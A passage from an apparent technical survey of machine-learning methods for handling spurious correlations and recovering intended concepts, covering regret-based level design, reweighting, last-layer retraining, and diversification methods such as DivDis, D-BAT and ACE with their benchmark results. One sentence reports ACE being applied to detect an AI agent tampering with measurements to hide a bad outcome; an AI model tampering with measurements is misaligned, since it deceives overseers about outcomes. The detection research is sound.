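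Both methods need an estimate of the best possible reward in each level. The practical version used the best result the agent had achieved in that level. For comparison, an idealized version calculated the true maximum by finding the best route through the maze.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese when conflict cases made up 1 percent of levels, while ordinary training needed 10 percent. ACCEL with the true maximum worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001 percent. The other versions failed when conflict cases became too rare. Some agents found the cheese in most places but missed it in particular ones.

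In the keys-and-chests game, however, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. The conflict levels had 10 keys and only 3 chests, so the agent was unlikely to get a high reward by chance. The best result so far was therefore well below the true maximum, which made the estimate of regret too low. This is a serious weakness because the method underestimates regret most in levels where the agent has never done well.

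Regret-based training also took about twice as long per run, 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two simpler games, because the system had to play extra levels to estimate regret. That's a small drawback if conflict cases are rare and hard to find by hand, but designers who can easily generate them could instead make them 10 percent of the training levels.

The method also assumes that the reward is correct in conflict cases, including ones the designers never considered. This assumption holds in these games because the program rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever it is. In a more complicated task, the adversary might find unusual situations where the written reward is wrong and train the agent to do the wrong thing there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest treating the true goal as uncertain in such cases.

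### Reweighting and retraining image classifiers

*Reweighting* is a simple way to give conflict cases more weight in training a classifier. If 1,000 photographs of faces include 10 conflict cases, counting each of these 99 times gives them the same total weight as the other 990. The word then predicts the label only half the time, while the expression always does. The gDRO method from the UrbanCars experiment works similarly but adjusts the weights during training.

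Both methods require knowing which pictures are conflict cases. Other methods estimate this by training one network, treating the pictures it classifies poorly as likely conflict cases, and giving those pictures more weight when training a second network. This can also give more weight to mislabeled pictures. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that these methods still use a validation set with many conflict cases to choose their settings.

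Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation. An image classifier usually computes a set of features, then combines them in a last layer that gives each one a weight. The method keeps the features and retrains only the last layer, using a small set of pictures in which the proxy doesn't predict the label. In the example with faces, the last layer computes $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ from the word $x_1$ and the expression $x_2$. On a set where half the smiling faces are marked SAD and half the unsmiling faces are marked HAPPY, retraining brings $w_1$ close to zero and increases $w_2$.

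This works only if the network has learned the intended feature. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on images with the usual backgrounds and with plain gray ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training pictures with matching bird and background | Usual backgrounds | Gray backgrounds |
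|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even when bird type and background were completely correlated in training, the classifier could recognize the birds when the backgrounds were removed. Its poor result with the usual backgrounds came mostly from how it combined the bird and background features. But these networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have had useful bird features before they saw Waterbirds.

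Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues. The top half was a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half was another digit, an item of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks classified none of the worst group correctly. Training a new last layer on balanced data gave high accuracy for the other digits and the clothing, so the networks had kept information that they did not use in their answers. This worked much less well for the cars and trucks. When 1 percent of the training images broke the correlation, retraining the last layer worked well for all three, which suggests that a few exceptions can help a network learn a difficult feature even if it still relies mainly on the easy one.

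The claim that retraining the last layer is "sufficient" seems too strong. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves classifiers susceptible to spurious correlations. One possible reason is that a retraining set balanced for one proxy can still contain another, as in the Whac-A-Mole problem.

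Later work has tried to reduce the need for labels that identify each group. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), for example, aims to do without them. This could save a lot of work when the labeled data already contains conflict cases that nobody has marked.

### When every labeled example fits both rules

Reweighting can't help when the two features are completely correlated in the training data, because there are no cases where they conflict to give more weight to. Retraining the last layer can still work if the network has learned both features, but it requires a balanced set of labeled pictures from outside the training data.

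Regret-based training in its usual form has the same limitation. When no training level was a conflict case, neither PLR nor the main version of ACCEL could find one. ACCEL succeeded when its edits could move the cheese anywhere in the maze, because those edits could create conflict cases and the game automatically gave the correct reward in each. An editing program could also put the word SAD on a photo of a smiling face, but somebody would still have to decide whether to label it "happy" or "sad".

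As in testing, designers have to think of the right variations, and Shah and colleagues point out that this is hard even in image classification. Unlabeled pictures from the new setting may contain conflict cases that nobody anticipated, but the methods in this section can't use them until someone labels them.

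## Training several models that agree on the labels and disagree elsewhere

When every labeled example fits more than one rule, one option is to train several classifiers that each follow a different rule, then choose among them later. Choosing still requires information that the original labels don't contain, but one well-chosen new label can be enough to decide between two trained classifiers, as with the picture of the cow in the desert.

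The methods below start from labeled source data and, in most cases, unlabeled target data that include some conflict cases. They produce two or more classifiers that all fit the source labels but give different answers on at least some new inputs. The classifiers are often *heads*, which are separate output layers on a shared network called the *backbone*. Training minimizes a total loss of the form

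$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(f_i) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}}(f_1,\dots,f_n)$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$th of $n$ classifiers. Its source loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the training examples, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the diversity loss, which is high when the classifiers are too similar. The methods differ mainly in how they measure similarity.

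Training the same network several times with different random seeds usually isn't enough to get models that disagree beyond the labeled data, because every run tends to use the same easy feature. Even when no feature is easier than the others, different runs may not learn different features. Lee and colleagues built a toy problem with three equally good inputs and found that independently trained models each used a roughly equal mix of all three.

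### Penalizing similar gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, proposed a method that uses only the labeled data. It compares the heads' *gradients*, which describe how much each head's output would change if each of its input features changed slightly. Two heads that rely on the same features tend to have gradients that point the same way. For heads $g_1$ and $g_2$, the similarity at one training example is

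$$\delta_{g_1,g_2}(h) = \nabla_h g_1^{\star}(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_2^{\star}(h)$$

where $h$ is the list of features that the backbone computes for the example, $g_i^{\star}$ is the highest of head $i$'s output scores, and $\nabla_h$ is the gradient with respect to those features. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The diversity loss adds up $\delta$ over all pairs of heads and all training examples.

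Suppose the backbone reduces each photograph of a face to two numbers, one for the word and one for the expression, and both are +1 for "happy" and −1 for "sad". A head that computes 2 × word has the gradient (2, 0). Its similarity is 4 to another head that computes 2 × word, 2 to a head that computes word + expression, and 0 to one that computes 2 × expression. All of these heads give the same outputs in training, so only the diversity loss favors the last one.

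Teney and colleagues justify the method with an approximation for an input $h$ near a training example $h^{\text{tr}}$:

$$g_i(h) \approx g_i(h^{\text{tr}}) + (h - h^{\text{tr}}) \cdot \nabla_h g_i^{\star}(h^{\text{tr}})$$

The labels keep the first term about the same for every head, so heads with different gradients must diverge as the input moves away from the training data. For example, if the word on a smiling face changes from HAPPY to SAD, the word head's output falls from 2 to −2, while the expression head's output stays at 2. Pushing the heads' weights apart wouldn't have this effect, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order.

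However, when Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) tried the method with two heads on pairs of joined digits in *Agree to Disagree*, a head learned a digit well only if it relied mostly on the easier one. Their explanation is that a neural network's gradients can be at right angles in many ways while carrying the same information. They acknowledge that more heads might help, and Teney and colleagues used up to 96. But the right number is hard to know in advance. Teney and colleagues warn that with too few heads, one head may mix intended and misleading features, and with too many, several heads may each learn only part of the intended rule.

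They also generally use a fixed, pretrained backbone. If it has already discarded the expression, no penalty on the heads can bring it back.

### Making the heads statistically independent

Unlabeled target data can show which differences between heads matter. *DivDis*, the method that Lee and colleagues introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains the heads so that knowing one head's answer to a target image gives no information about another's. Its diversity loss is the *mutual information* between each pair of heads:

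$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\otimes p(\hat y_j)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is head $i$'s answer to a random target image, and $p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)$ gives the frequency of each combination of answers. The product $p(\hat y_i)\otimes p(\hat y_j)$ gives what those frequencies would be if the two answers were independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the actual frequencies are from these and is zero when they match.

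If two heads each answer "happy" on half the images and their answers are independent, each of the four combinations of answers occurs on 25 percent of the images. If two such heads always agree or always disagree, they have 1 bit of mutual information, the maximum for a two-way answer, because either head's answer reveals the other's. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information over simple disagreement because a head could reverse another head's answer on every target image while relying on the same feature.

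Mutual information alone has an easy loophole. A head that answers "happy" to every target image has zero mutual information with any other head. DivDis therefore has an optional second penalty,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr)$$

where $p(y)$ is the expected share of each label in the target data. Researchers can use the shares in the source data if they expect the two to be similar. The full objective is

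$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(f_i) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i)\bigr] + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. One training step takes about twice as much time and memory as an ordinary step, because the network processes a batch of target images as well as a batch of source images.

Training the heads to be independent can also favor the rules a person would name. Four rules fit the photographs of faces: the expression rule, the word rule, and two compound rules, "both required" and "either suffices". If expression and word are independent and balanced in the target data, the expression and word rules have zero mutual information. Each of them has 0.31 bits of mutual information with either compound rule, and the two compound rules have 0.12 bits with each other. The objective therefore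 favors the expression and word rules, provided the two features really are independent.

DivDis doesn't require the heads to be confident, though. A head that gives every target image a 50 percent chance of being "happy" minimizes both penalties when the labels are balanced. Daniels and colleagues argue that this makes DivDis more likely to learn mixtures of concepts.

### Rewarding disagreement on every target image

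*D-BAT* (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), the method in *Agree to Disagree*, rewards disagreement directly. It trains a first model $h_1$ in the usual way, then keeps it fixed while training a second model $h_2$ to fit the source labels and disagree with $h_1$ on the unlabeled images. The two models are separate networks with no shared backbone. The penalty for agreement on an unlabeled image $\tilde x$ is

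$$\mathcal{A}_{\tilde x}(h_1,h_2) = -\ln\left(p_{h_1,\tilde x}^{(0)}\,p_{h_2,\tilde x}^{(1)} + p_{h_1,\tilde x}^{(1)}\,p_{h_2,\tilde x}^{(0)}\right)$$

where $p_{h,\tilde x}^{(y)}$ is the probability that model $h$ gives to label $y$. The sum in parentheses is the chance that the models would disagree if each picked a label at random according to its own probabilities. If $h_1$ gives "happy" a probability of 0.9 and $h_2$ does too, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If $h_2$ gives "happy" only 0.1, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. A weight $\alpha$ sets the importance of these penalties relative to the source loss.

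Pagliardini and colleagues derive the method from a bound on the first model's error. They assume that some rule is right on both source and target data. That rule is one of the fitting rules, so $h_1$ can't be wrong on more target images than it and the most different fitting rule disagree on. If the two disagree on 10 percent of the target images, $h_1$ is wrong on at most 10 percent. Training $h_2$ is an attempt to find that most different rule.

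They also prove that, in a simple case, D-BAT's second model uses only the feature that the first model ignores. In this case, two features always match the label in the source data, the first model uses only one of them, and the unlabeled data consist entirely of examples where the two features conflict, with both kinds of conflict equally common. The proof shows why the unlabeled data must contain the features in new combinations, but it does not cover unlabeled data that also include many ordinary images.

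Pagliardini and colleagues chose to train the models one after the other. They had some success training both at once, but found it unstable. In a toy problem, it produced two relatively simple boundaries, but these were more complex than those from sequential training and didn't include the simplest one, which might have been right. The four rules for the faces suggest one way this could happen. "Both required" and "either suffices" disagree on every conflict case, just as the expression and word rules do, so the agreement penalty is the same for both pairs. But if the first model already follows the word, only the expression rule disagrees with it on every conflict case.

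When neither feature is much easier to learn, the first model in sequential training may use a mixture of both. Daniels and colleagues point out that its boundary can then run through the middle of the conflict cases, so disagreeing with it doesn't lead the second model to a clear concept.

The second model can also learn a shortcut for disagreeing. Suppose the first model classifies by the word, and the target photographs are darker than the source photographs. The second model could classify by the word in bright photographs and give the opposite answer in dark ones. It would fit every label and disagree with the first model on every target image without using the expression. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling source from target data is easier than learning another feature. They found that larger networks needed a smaller $\alpha$, which they attribute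 partly to such networks learning these shortcuts more easily. Across their experiments, $\alpha$ ranged from one millionth to 1.

The unlabeled images don't have to come from the setting where people will use the classifier. For a task with digits joined to cars or trucks, Pagliardini and colleagues also tried unlabeled images of digits joined to other things, such as frogs and cats. On a toy problem, they generated the unlabeled points by searching near the training points for places where the models could disagree. This search doesn't work for deep networks, because tiny changes to an image that have nothing to do with either concept can change a network's prediction. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) builds on D-BAT and proposes another way to avoid needing a separate unlabeled set.

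### Disagreeing only where the heads already differ

Most target images may be ordinary ones on which both heads should agree. *ACE* (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), the method of Daniels and colleagues, therefore selects only the target images on which the heads already seem most likely to disagree, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those. Small initial differences can then grow until the heads learn different concepts.

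With two heads and labels 0 and 1, there are two kinds of disagreement. In group (0,1), head one answers 0 and head two answers 1, and in group (1,0) the answers are reversed. (The paper's definition prints (0,1) for both groups, but its later formula makes clear that the second should be (1,0).) For each target image $x$ and group $g$, ACE calculates the probability that the heads' answers fall into that group:

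$$p^{g}(x) = \prod_{j} p_{\theta_j}(c_j^{g} \mid x)$$

Here $c_j^g$ is the answer that group $g$ assigns to head $j$, and $\theta_j$ stands for that head's weights. Somebody has to specify a lower bound $\bar r_g$ on the share of target images in each group. With $N_T$ target images, ACE selects the $k_g = \lfloor N_T\,\bar r_g\rfloor$ images with the highest probability for each group, where the brackets mean rounding down. The loss on the target data is

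$$\mathcal{L}_T = \sum_g \frac{\lambda_g}{k_g}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{top-}k_g}\ \sum_j -\ln p_{\theta_j}(c_j^{g}\mid x)$$

where $\lambda_g$ is the group's weight. This treats the group's answers as if they were the correct labels for the selected images. The other target images have no direct effect on that training step.

Suppose there are 10 unlabeled photographs and the lower bound on the mix rate is 0.2. Splitting the bound evenly between the two groups gives 0.1 for each, so $k = 1$ per group. The table shows four of the photographs, with "happy" as label 1. The other six score below the highest value in each column.

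| Photograph | Head one, P(1) | Head two, P(1) | Score for (0,1) | Score for (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | **0.42** | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 | **0.35** |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Photograph 1 has the highest score for (0,1), which is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Its loss is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.6 = 0.87. Photograph 2 has the highest score for (1,0), with a loss of −ln 0.7 − ln 0.5 = 1.05. With both weights set to 1, the total target loss is 1.92.

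Training then moves head one toward "sad" and head two toward "happy" on photograph 1, and does the reverse on photograph 2. If we could adjust the outputs for photograph 1 directly with one gradient step of size 1, head one's probability of "happy" would fall from 0.30 to 0.24 and head two's would rise from 0.60 to 0.69. The score for (0,1) would rise from 0.42 to 0.52. In a real network, the same change in weights also affects similar photographs. ACE selects again from the next batch.

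D-BAT's penalty would also apply to photograph 3, although both heads give "happy" a fairly high probability and are probably right. ACE applies no penalty to this photograph.

Daniels and colleagues start the bound at zero and raise it steadily over training, so early steps use only the clearest disagreements. This matters because the method can reinforce its own mistakes. For example, if photograph 1 is really an ordinary picture of an unsmiling face marked SAD, the step above moves head two away from the right answer.

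Treating the selected answers as definite labels also pushes the heads' boundaries away from dense clusters of images. This helps if the gaps between clusters correspond to human concepts, as Daniels and colleagues assume. They also report that ACE, unlike D-BAT, can train both heads at once without becoming unstable.

Splitting the bound evenly can set it too high for a rare group. In the CelebA test, one kind of conflict case makes up 49 percent of the target data and the other only 1 percent, but an overall bound of 0.1 would require 5 percent in each group. The version used for such data pools the scores from both groups and selects the highest ones overall. It no longer requires both kinds of disagreement, so the "both required" and "either suffices" rules can satisfy it just as well as the expression and word rules can.

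The even split is harder to use with more than two concepts. $F$ concepts give $2^F - 2$ disagreement groups, the same as the number of open types of input for $F$ features, so four concepts give 14 groups. In a batch of 64 target images with an overall bound of 0.2, each group's share is 0.9 images, which rounds down to zero. The pooled version would still select 13 image-and-group pairs, but they might all come from a few groups. Daniels and colleagues used two heads in all their experiments, so it's unclear how well ACE would separate more concepts.

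### Why the mix rate matters

The mix rate $r$, the share of target data that are conflict cases, determines which of these losses fits the task. (It's not the same as the "mix ratio" in the DivDis experiments, which describes how far the source data break the correlation.) Suppose there are two concepts and each gives label 1 to half the target images. If we code the labels as +1 and −1, their product is +1 when the concepts agree and −1 when they disagree. The correlation is the average of this product:

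$$\rho = (1-r) - r = 1 - 2r$$

The first concept's label tells us the second's except for whether the two disagree. That leaves $H(r)$ bits of uncertainty out of the original 1 bit, so the mutual information is

$$I = 1 - H(r), \qquad H(r) = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

| Mix rate | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
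| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

DivDis therefore suits target data in which about half the images are conflict cases, and D-BAT suits data in which nearly all are. ACE needs only a lower bound on the proportion of conflict cases.

A wrong assumption about how often the concepts disagree can cause many errors. Suppose 10 of 100 target images are conflict cases. Two balanced heads are independent only if they disagree on 50 images, so independent heads disagree on at least 40 images where the concepts agree. One head must be wrong on each of those, so the heads average at least 20 errors each. Heads that disagree on all 100 images average at least 45 errors each. ACE with a bound of 0.5 has a similar problem to DivDis, because it would train the heads to disagree on 50 images. With a bound of 0.1, it would select 10 images, which could all be real conflict cases.

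Setting the bound far below the true mix rate is safe but wastes data. If half the target images are conflict cases, training with a bound of 0.1 uses at most a fifth of them in each step. Daniels and colleagues found that ACE with this bound performed worse as the true mix rate rose.

The mix rate also explains a dispute about DivDis. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure" of diversity. Their evidence is a toy problem on a plane where the first classifier has a horizontal boundary and the natural alternative is vertical. All the unlabeled points are conflict cases, so the two classifiers disagree on every one. Their mutual information is therefore at its maximum, and minimizing it would lead to a diagonal boundary instead. In Lee and colleagues' version, the unlabeled points cover all four quadrants, so the horizontal and vertical classifiers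 disagree on about half of them and are nearly independent. Minimizing mutual information therefore suits this version, although the objection is correct for the toy problem where every unlabeled point is a conflict case.

The ideal mix rate for DivDis is 0.5 only if at least one of the concepts is balanced. Let $q_i^y$ be the share of target images to which concept $i$ gives label $y$. Independent concepts then disagree at the rate

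$$r^{*} = q_1^0\,q_2^1 + q_1^1\,q_2^0$$

In one of the CelebA tests, the hair color label is 0 for 86 percent of the pictures and the gender label is 0 for 38 percent. The formula gives $r^*$ = 0.86 × 0.62 + 0.14 × 0.38 = 0.59, while the actual mix rate was 0.5. When Daniels and colleagues raised the mix rate to 0.75, these percentages changed and $r^*$ also came to 0.75, so DivDis's assumption held at a mix rate well above one half.

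### When the right answer has the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues formalize these assumptions through *proper scoring*. A loss is proper if no answer has a lower loss than the correct one. Here the correct answer is a pair of heads that each predict one concept's labels with certainty. Daniels and colleagues ask when this pair reaches zero, the minimum possible value of each method's loss on the target data.

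For DivDis, the correct pair of heads has zero mutual information only if the concepts are independent, which requires $r = r^*$. For D-BAT, the correct pair has zero loss only if the concepts disagree on every target image. For ACE, the correct pair has zero loss if every group contains at least $k$ images, where $k$ is the number the method selects. Suppose 5 of 100 target images belong to group (0,1). With $k = 5$, the correct heads give exactly those images a score of 1, and the loss is zero. With $k = 6$, the selection must include an image from outside the group, and at least one correct head gives that image's assigned label a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite.

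The proofs consider only the target loss, so they may make DivDis and D-BAT look more fragile than they are in practice. The source labels limit how far the heads can disagree on ordinary images. Suppose an ordinary image appears equally often in the source and target data, and D-BAT's first model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. Minimizing D-BAT's total loss on that image alone makes the second model give the correct label a probability of about 0.51 when $\alpha = 1$, 0.92 when $\alpha = 0.1$, and 1 when $\alpha = 0.01$. A small $\alpha$ therefore does little harm on ordinary images, while on conflict cases there are no labels to limit the disagreement. This may be why D-BAT can work when only some of the target data are conflict cases. Its success then depends on choosing $\alpha$ well, which is hard without target labels.

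A proper loss doesn't penalize the right answer, but other pairs of heads may have an equally low loss, so a method also needs something that favors the right answer. Daniels and colleagues note that training the heads on the source labels alone is also proper, but nothing in that loss makes the heads differ. ACE has a milder version of this problem. If 50 of 100 target images are conflict cases and the bound is 0.1, heads that disagree correctly on 10 of them can reach zero target loss whatever they do on the other 40. To find the right answer among those with the same loss, ACE relies mostly on the expectation that a network will treat similar images alike.

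### Estimating the bound without target labels

Sometimes designers know enough about the task to set the bound themselves or to rule out one kind of conflict case. Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to a task in which an AI agent may tamper with measurements to hide a bad outcome. The agent never tampered when the outcome was good, so they trained the heads to disagree in only one direction.

Otherwise, they propose estimating the bound from the *validation loss*, the loss on held-out source and target data. ACE averages its target loss over the selected images, so selecting more images doesn't by itself increase that loss. The validation loss should therefore stay about the same as the bound rises, until the bound exceeds the true mix rate and ACE has to select ordinary images too.

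Suppose 30 of 100 target images are conflict cases, evenly split between the groups, and both heads give the right labels a probability of 0.99. With any bound up to 0.3, the average loss per selected image is about 0.02. With a bound of 0.4, ACE selects 20 images for each group, but only 15 of them belong there. The other 5 each have a loss of about 4.6, which raises the average to about 1.2. The designers would choose 0.3, the highest bound before the loss jumps.

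This example keeps the heads fixed, but the procedure trains new ones for each bound. Heads trained with a bound of 0.4 may learn to disagree on some ordinary images. If they also disagree consistently on held-out images, the target part of the validation loss could stay low. The source part should help reveal the problem when those ordinary images resemble the source data, but it is less useful if the heads can distinguish source images from target images.

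Daniels and colleagues tested the procedure on four image datasets. They varied the overall bound and the bound for the smaller group, trained ACE with each combination, and estimated how the validation loss changed. The procedure gave a very strong signal of the mix rate on synthetic images and a moderately strong one on more realistic photographs.

Using this signal to choose a bound requires a threshold for how much the loss may rise. They suggest the highest bound whose validation loss falls within the 20th percentile, but elsewhere they describe the threshold as 20 percent of the range, which can give a different answer. They chose the threshold knowing the true mix rates and test results, so the experiments don't show that it would work on a new dataset. The procedure also takes many training runs.

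The other settings, such as the weight of the diversity loss and when to stop training, also need tuning. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out source data worked well for choosing them for DivDis on Waterbirds, where the source data contain some conflict cases. Daniels and colleagues argue that it should be much less useful under complete correlation, because a head that follows the proxy gets every source example right. They use the total validation loss instead, which tracked test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE. For DivDis and D-BAT, it tracked test accuracy well only when the mix rate was close to the one each loss assumes.

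## How well these methods recover both labelings of an image set

Researchers measure the accuracy of the better head to see whether a method has found the intended rule. They also average the accuracy of both heads, each on its own labeling, to see whether the method has found both rules. If one head recognizes birds and the other uses a mixture of bird and background, the better head's accuracy is high but the average is much lower.

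### The benchmark of faces and words

The photographs of faces marked HAPPY or SAD come from HappyFaces, a benchmark that the company Aligned AI released in 2022. In its labeled set, the expression always matches the word. The unlabeled set also includes pictures where the two conflict, and the validation set has equal numbers of all four combinations of expression and word. Aligned AI withheld a similar test set. A method must produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, without information about which combination an unlabeled picture shows.

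The benchmark uses two scores that favor methods needing few conflict cases. One is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right more than 90 percent of the time. The other is the average accuracy over mix rates from 0 to 30 percent, where 1 is perfect. A method can reach an accuracy of 0.75 without learning the expression labels, because two classifiers that both classify by the word get every word label and half of the expression labels right.

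Aligned AI compared DivDis with two versions of its own method, which it hadn't yet published. It reported an accuracy of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 percent, and an average of 0.903 over the whole range. The range was hard for DivDis, which works best at a mix rate of about 50 percent. The range also includes a mix rate of zero, where there are no conflict cases to learn from, so an average of 1 isn't a realistic target.

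One commenter pointed out that the task resembles *clustering*, or sorting unlabeled data into groups of similar items. A program could sort the unlabeled pictures into four clusters and use the labeled pictures to identify the two in which expression and word match. One classifier would then call the third cluster "happy" and the fourth "sad", and another would do the reverse, which gives the expression and word rules. The commenter didn't expect this procedure to win, because the clustering step ignores the labels. The procedure also assumes that each rule calls exactly one of the two new clusters "happy", so it would never produce the "both required" and "either suffices" rules, even though they fit the same four clusters.

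Another commenter asked how to stop people from cropping the pictures to train one classifier on the face at the top and the other on the word at the bottom. Cropping would earn a high score, but only because somebody already knew the two features. In a third comment, someone accepted that this would be cheating in a benchmark but argued that a buyer would want a commercial product to use such knowledge. Aligned AI replied that the benchmark was a toy model of software that would monitor a deployed classifier and assist engineers who know the subject.

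In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman describe an Aligned AI demonstration based on an apocryphal story about a military tank detector. They collected photographs of tanks on bright days and of empty forests on dark days, then fine-tuned a version of CLIP to tell them apart. The classifier separated the training pictures perfectly by brightness but failed on new ones. Aligned AI's method produced a second classifier, and the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most made it obvious which one recognized tanks. The post gives no accuracy figures and doesn't explain the algorithm, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how reliably the method works.

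### Existing datasets with the exceptions removed

Waterbirds is a more natural test if the correlation in its labeled pictures is complete. Lee and colleagues made such a version by removing water birds on land and land birds on water from the source data and keeping them in the target data. They did the same with CelebA for several pairs of attributes, such as an open mouth and lipstick. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. For DivDis, this is the accuracy of the head they chose using 16 target labels.

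| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA: open mouth, with lipstick as proxy | CelebA: attractive, with smile as proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 |
| JTT | 26.5 | 51.2 | 59.8 |
| gDRO | 47.1 | 59.3 | 61.3 |
| DivDis | 82.4 | 85.6 | 68.5 |

On Waterbirds, every method except DivDis scored below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. But JTT and gDRO work by reweighting examples, and the labeled data had no conflict cases to reweight. A better baseline is to train two networks independently and choose the better one with the same kind of help DivDis gets. This reached only 36.0 percent, so most of DivDis's advantage came from training the heads to differ. The penalty that keeps each head's answers balanced contributed less on Waterbirds, where accuracy without it was 77.5 percent.

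On images of digits joined to cars or trucks, DivDis classified the vehicles with over 75 percent accuracy, while the other three methods did no better than chance. This is the accuracy of one head on the intended labels.

The benefit was much smaller in a medical test. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a drain that doctors inserted to treat it, so a classifier can detect the drain instead of the disease. Lee and colleagues measured the probability that a classifier scores a diseased patient without a drain higher than a healthy patient. It was 0.717 with ordinary training and 0.737 with DivDis. Unlike the modified datasets, these X-rays include labeled patients who have the disease but no drain, so the two rules don't fit the labels equally well.

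### Comparing the methods at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets, with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Four contain images: digits joined to clothing (FMNIST-MNIST), digits joined to vehicles (CIFAR-MNIST), Waterbirds and CelebA. In their version of CelebA, the labeled pictures show only blond women and dark-haired men. The other two are a two-dimensional toy problem and a collection of sentence pairs. The researchers trained two heads with each method and measured how much it improved the average accuracy on the two labelings over ordinary training.

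Each method did best where its assumption held. DivDis had its best results at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. Setting ACE's bound correctly mattered as much as choosing ACE. With a bound of 0.1, ACE beat every other method at a mix rate of 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, it did poorly at mix rates below 0.5 but beat every other method at 0.5 and above, even at the rates that suited DivDis and D-BAT.

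On the two realistic image datasets and the sentence pairs, a bound that was too high did less harm than these averages suggest. In Daniels and colleagues' comparison of worst-group accuracy on the intended labels alone, ACE with a bound of 0.5 roughly matched or beat the other methods at nearly every mix rate. Raising the bound gradually during training also helped ACE considerably at low mix rates.

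On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis was more accurate on the intended labels than on the proxy labels, although both fit the training data and ordinary training tends to produce models that follow the proxy. Scoring only the intended labels would therefore overstate how well DivDis separated the two labelings.

Several choices in the comparison may have favored ACE:

- For the toy problem, Daniels and colleagues replaced Lee and colleagues' evenly spread points with four tight clusters. This suits ACE, which tends to put boundaries in the gaps between clusters.
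- They used ACE's separate selection for each kind of conflict case on the balanced datasets, and its pooled selection on the unbalanced ones. Reversing this choice made the results noticeably worse, and a designer with only unlabeled data might not know which version to use.
- Each D-BAT model got half the training time and half the batch size, because D-BAT trains its models one after the other.
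- They tuned the weight of each method's disagreement loss at the datasets' default mix rates, mostly about 0.5, using a criterion that they acknowledge is less suitable for DivDis and D-BAT.

Two of the researchers, Armstrong and Gorman, worked at Aligned AI, which partly funded the study. The paper describes ACE as patent pending. These facts make independent tests more valuable, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

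In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared DivDis and D-BAT using the code published by each method's developers. To make the comparison fairer, they trained DivDis's classifiers one after the other, like D-BAT's. D-BAT did best when every unlabeled picture was a conflict case, and DivDis did best when half were. On images that join digits to vehicles, moving away from the best proportion of conflict cases lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The effect was smaller on CelebA, for which the table shows average accuracy on hair color in percent.

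| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained sequentially |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

Here the main benefit came from having conflict cases at all. Raising the mix rate from 0.5 to 1 changed the results by less than 2 points, and the two methods were about equally accurate at the rate that should have favored D-BAT.

Benoit and colleagues tested whether a smaller weight on the disagreement loss would help. On the joined images, they used labeled conflict cases to choose the best weight separately for each mix rate. Each method still did best at the same mix rate as before, and larger weights generally gave better accuracy.

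### Birds and backgrounds in ordinary Waterbirds

In the original Waterbirds data, 240 of the 4,795 labeled pictures (about 5 percent) are conflict cases. Their labels push both heads toward the bird rule, which makes that rule easier to learn but the background rule harder to recover.

Daniels and colleagues trained both heads on the bird labels and obtained these results, in percent. The ± figures show the variation between runs.

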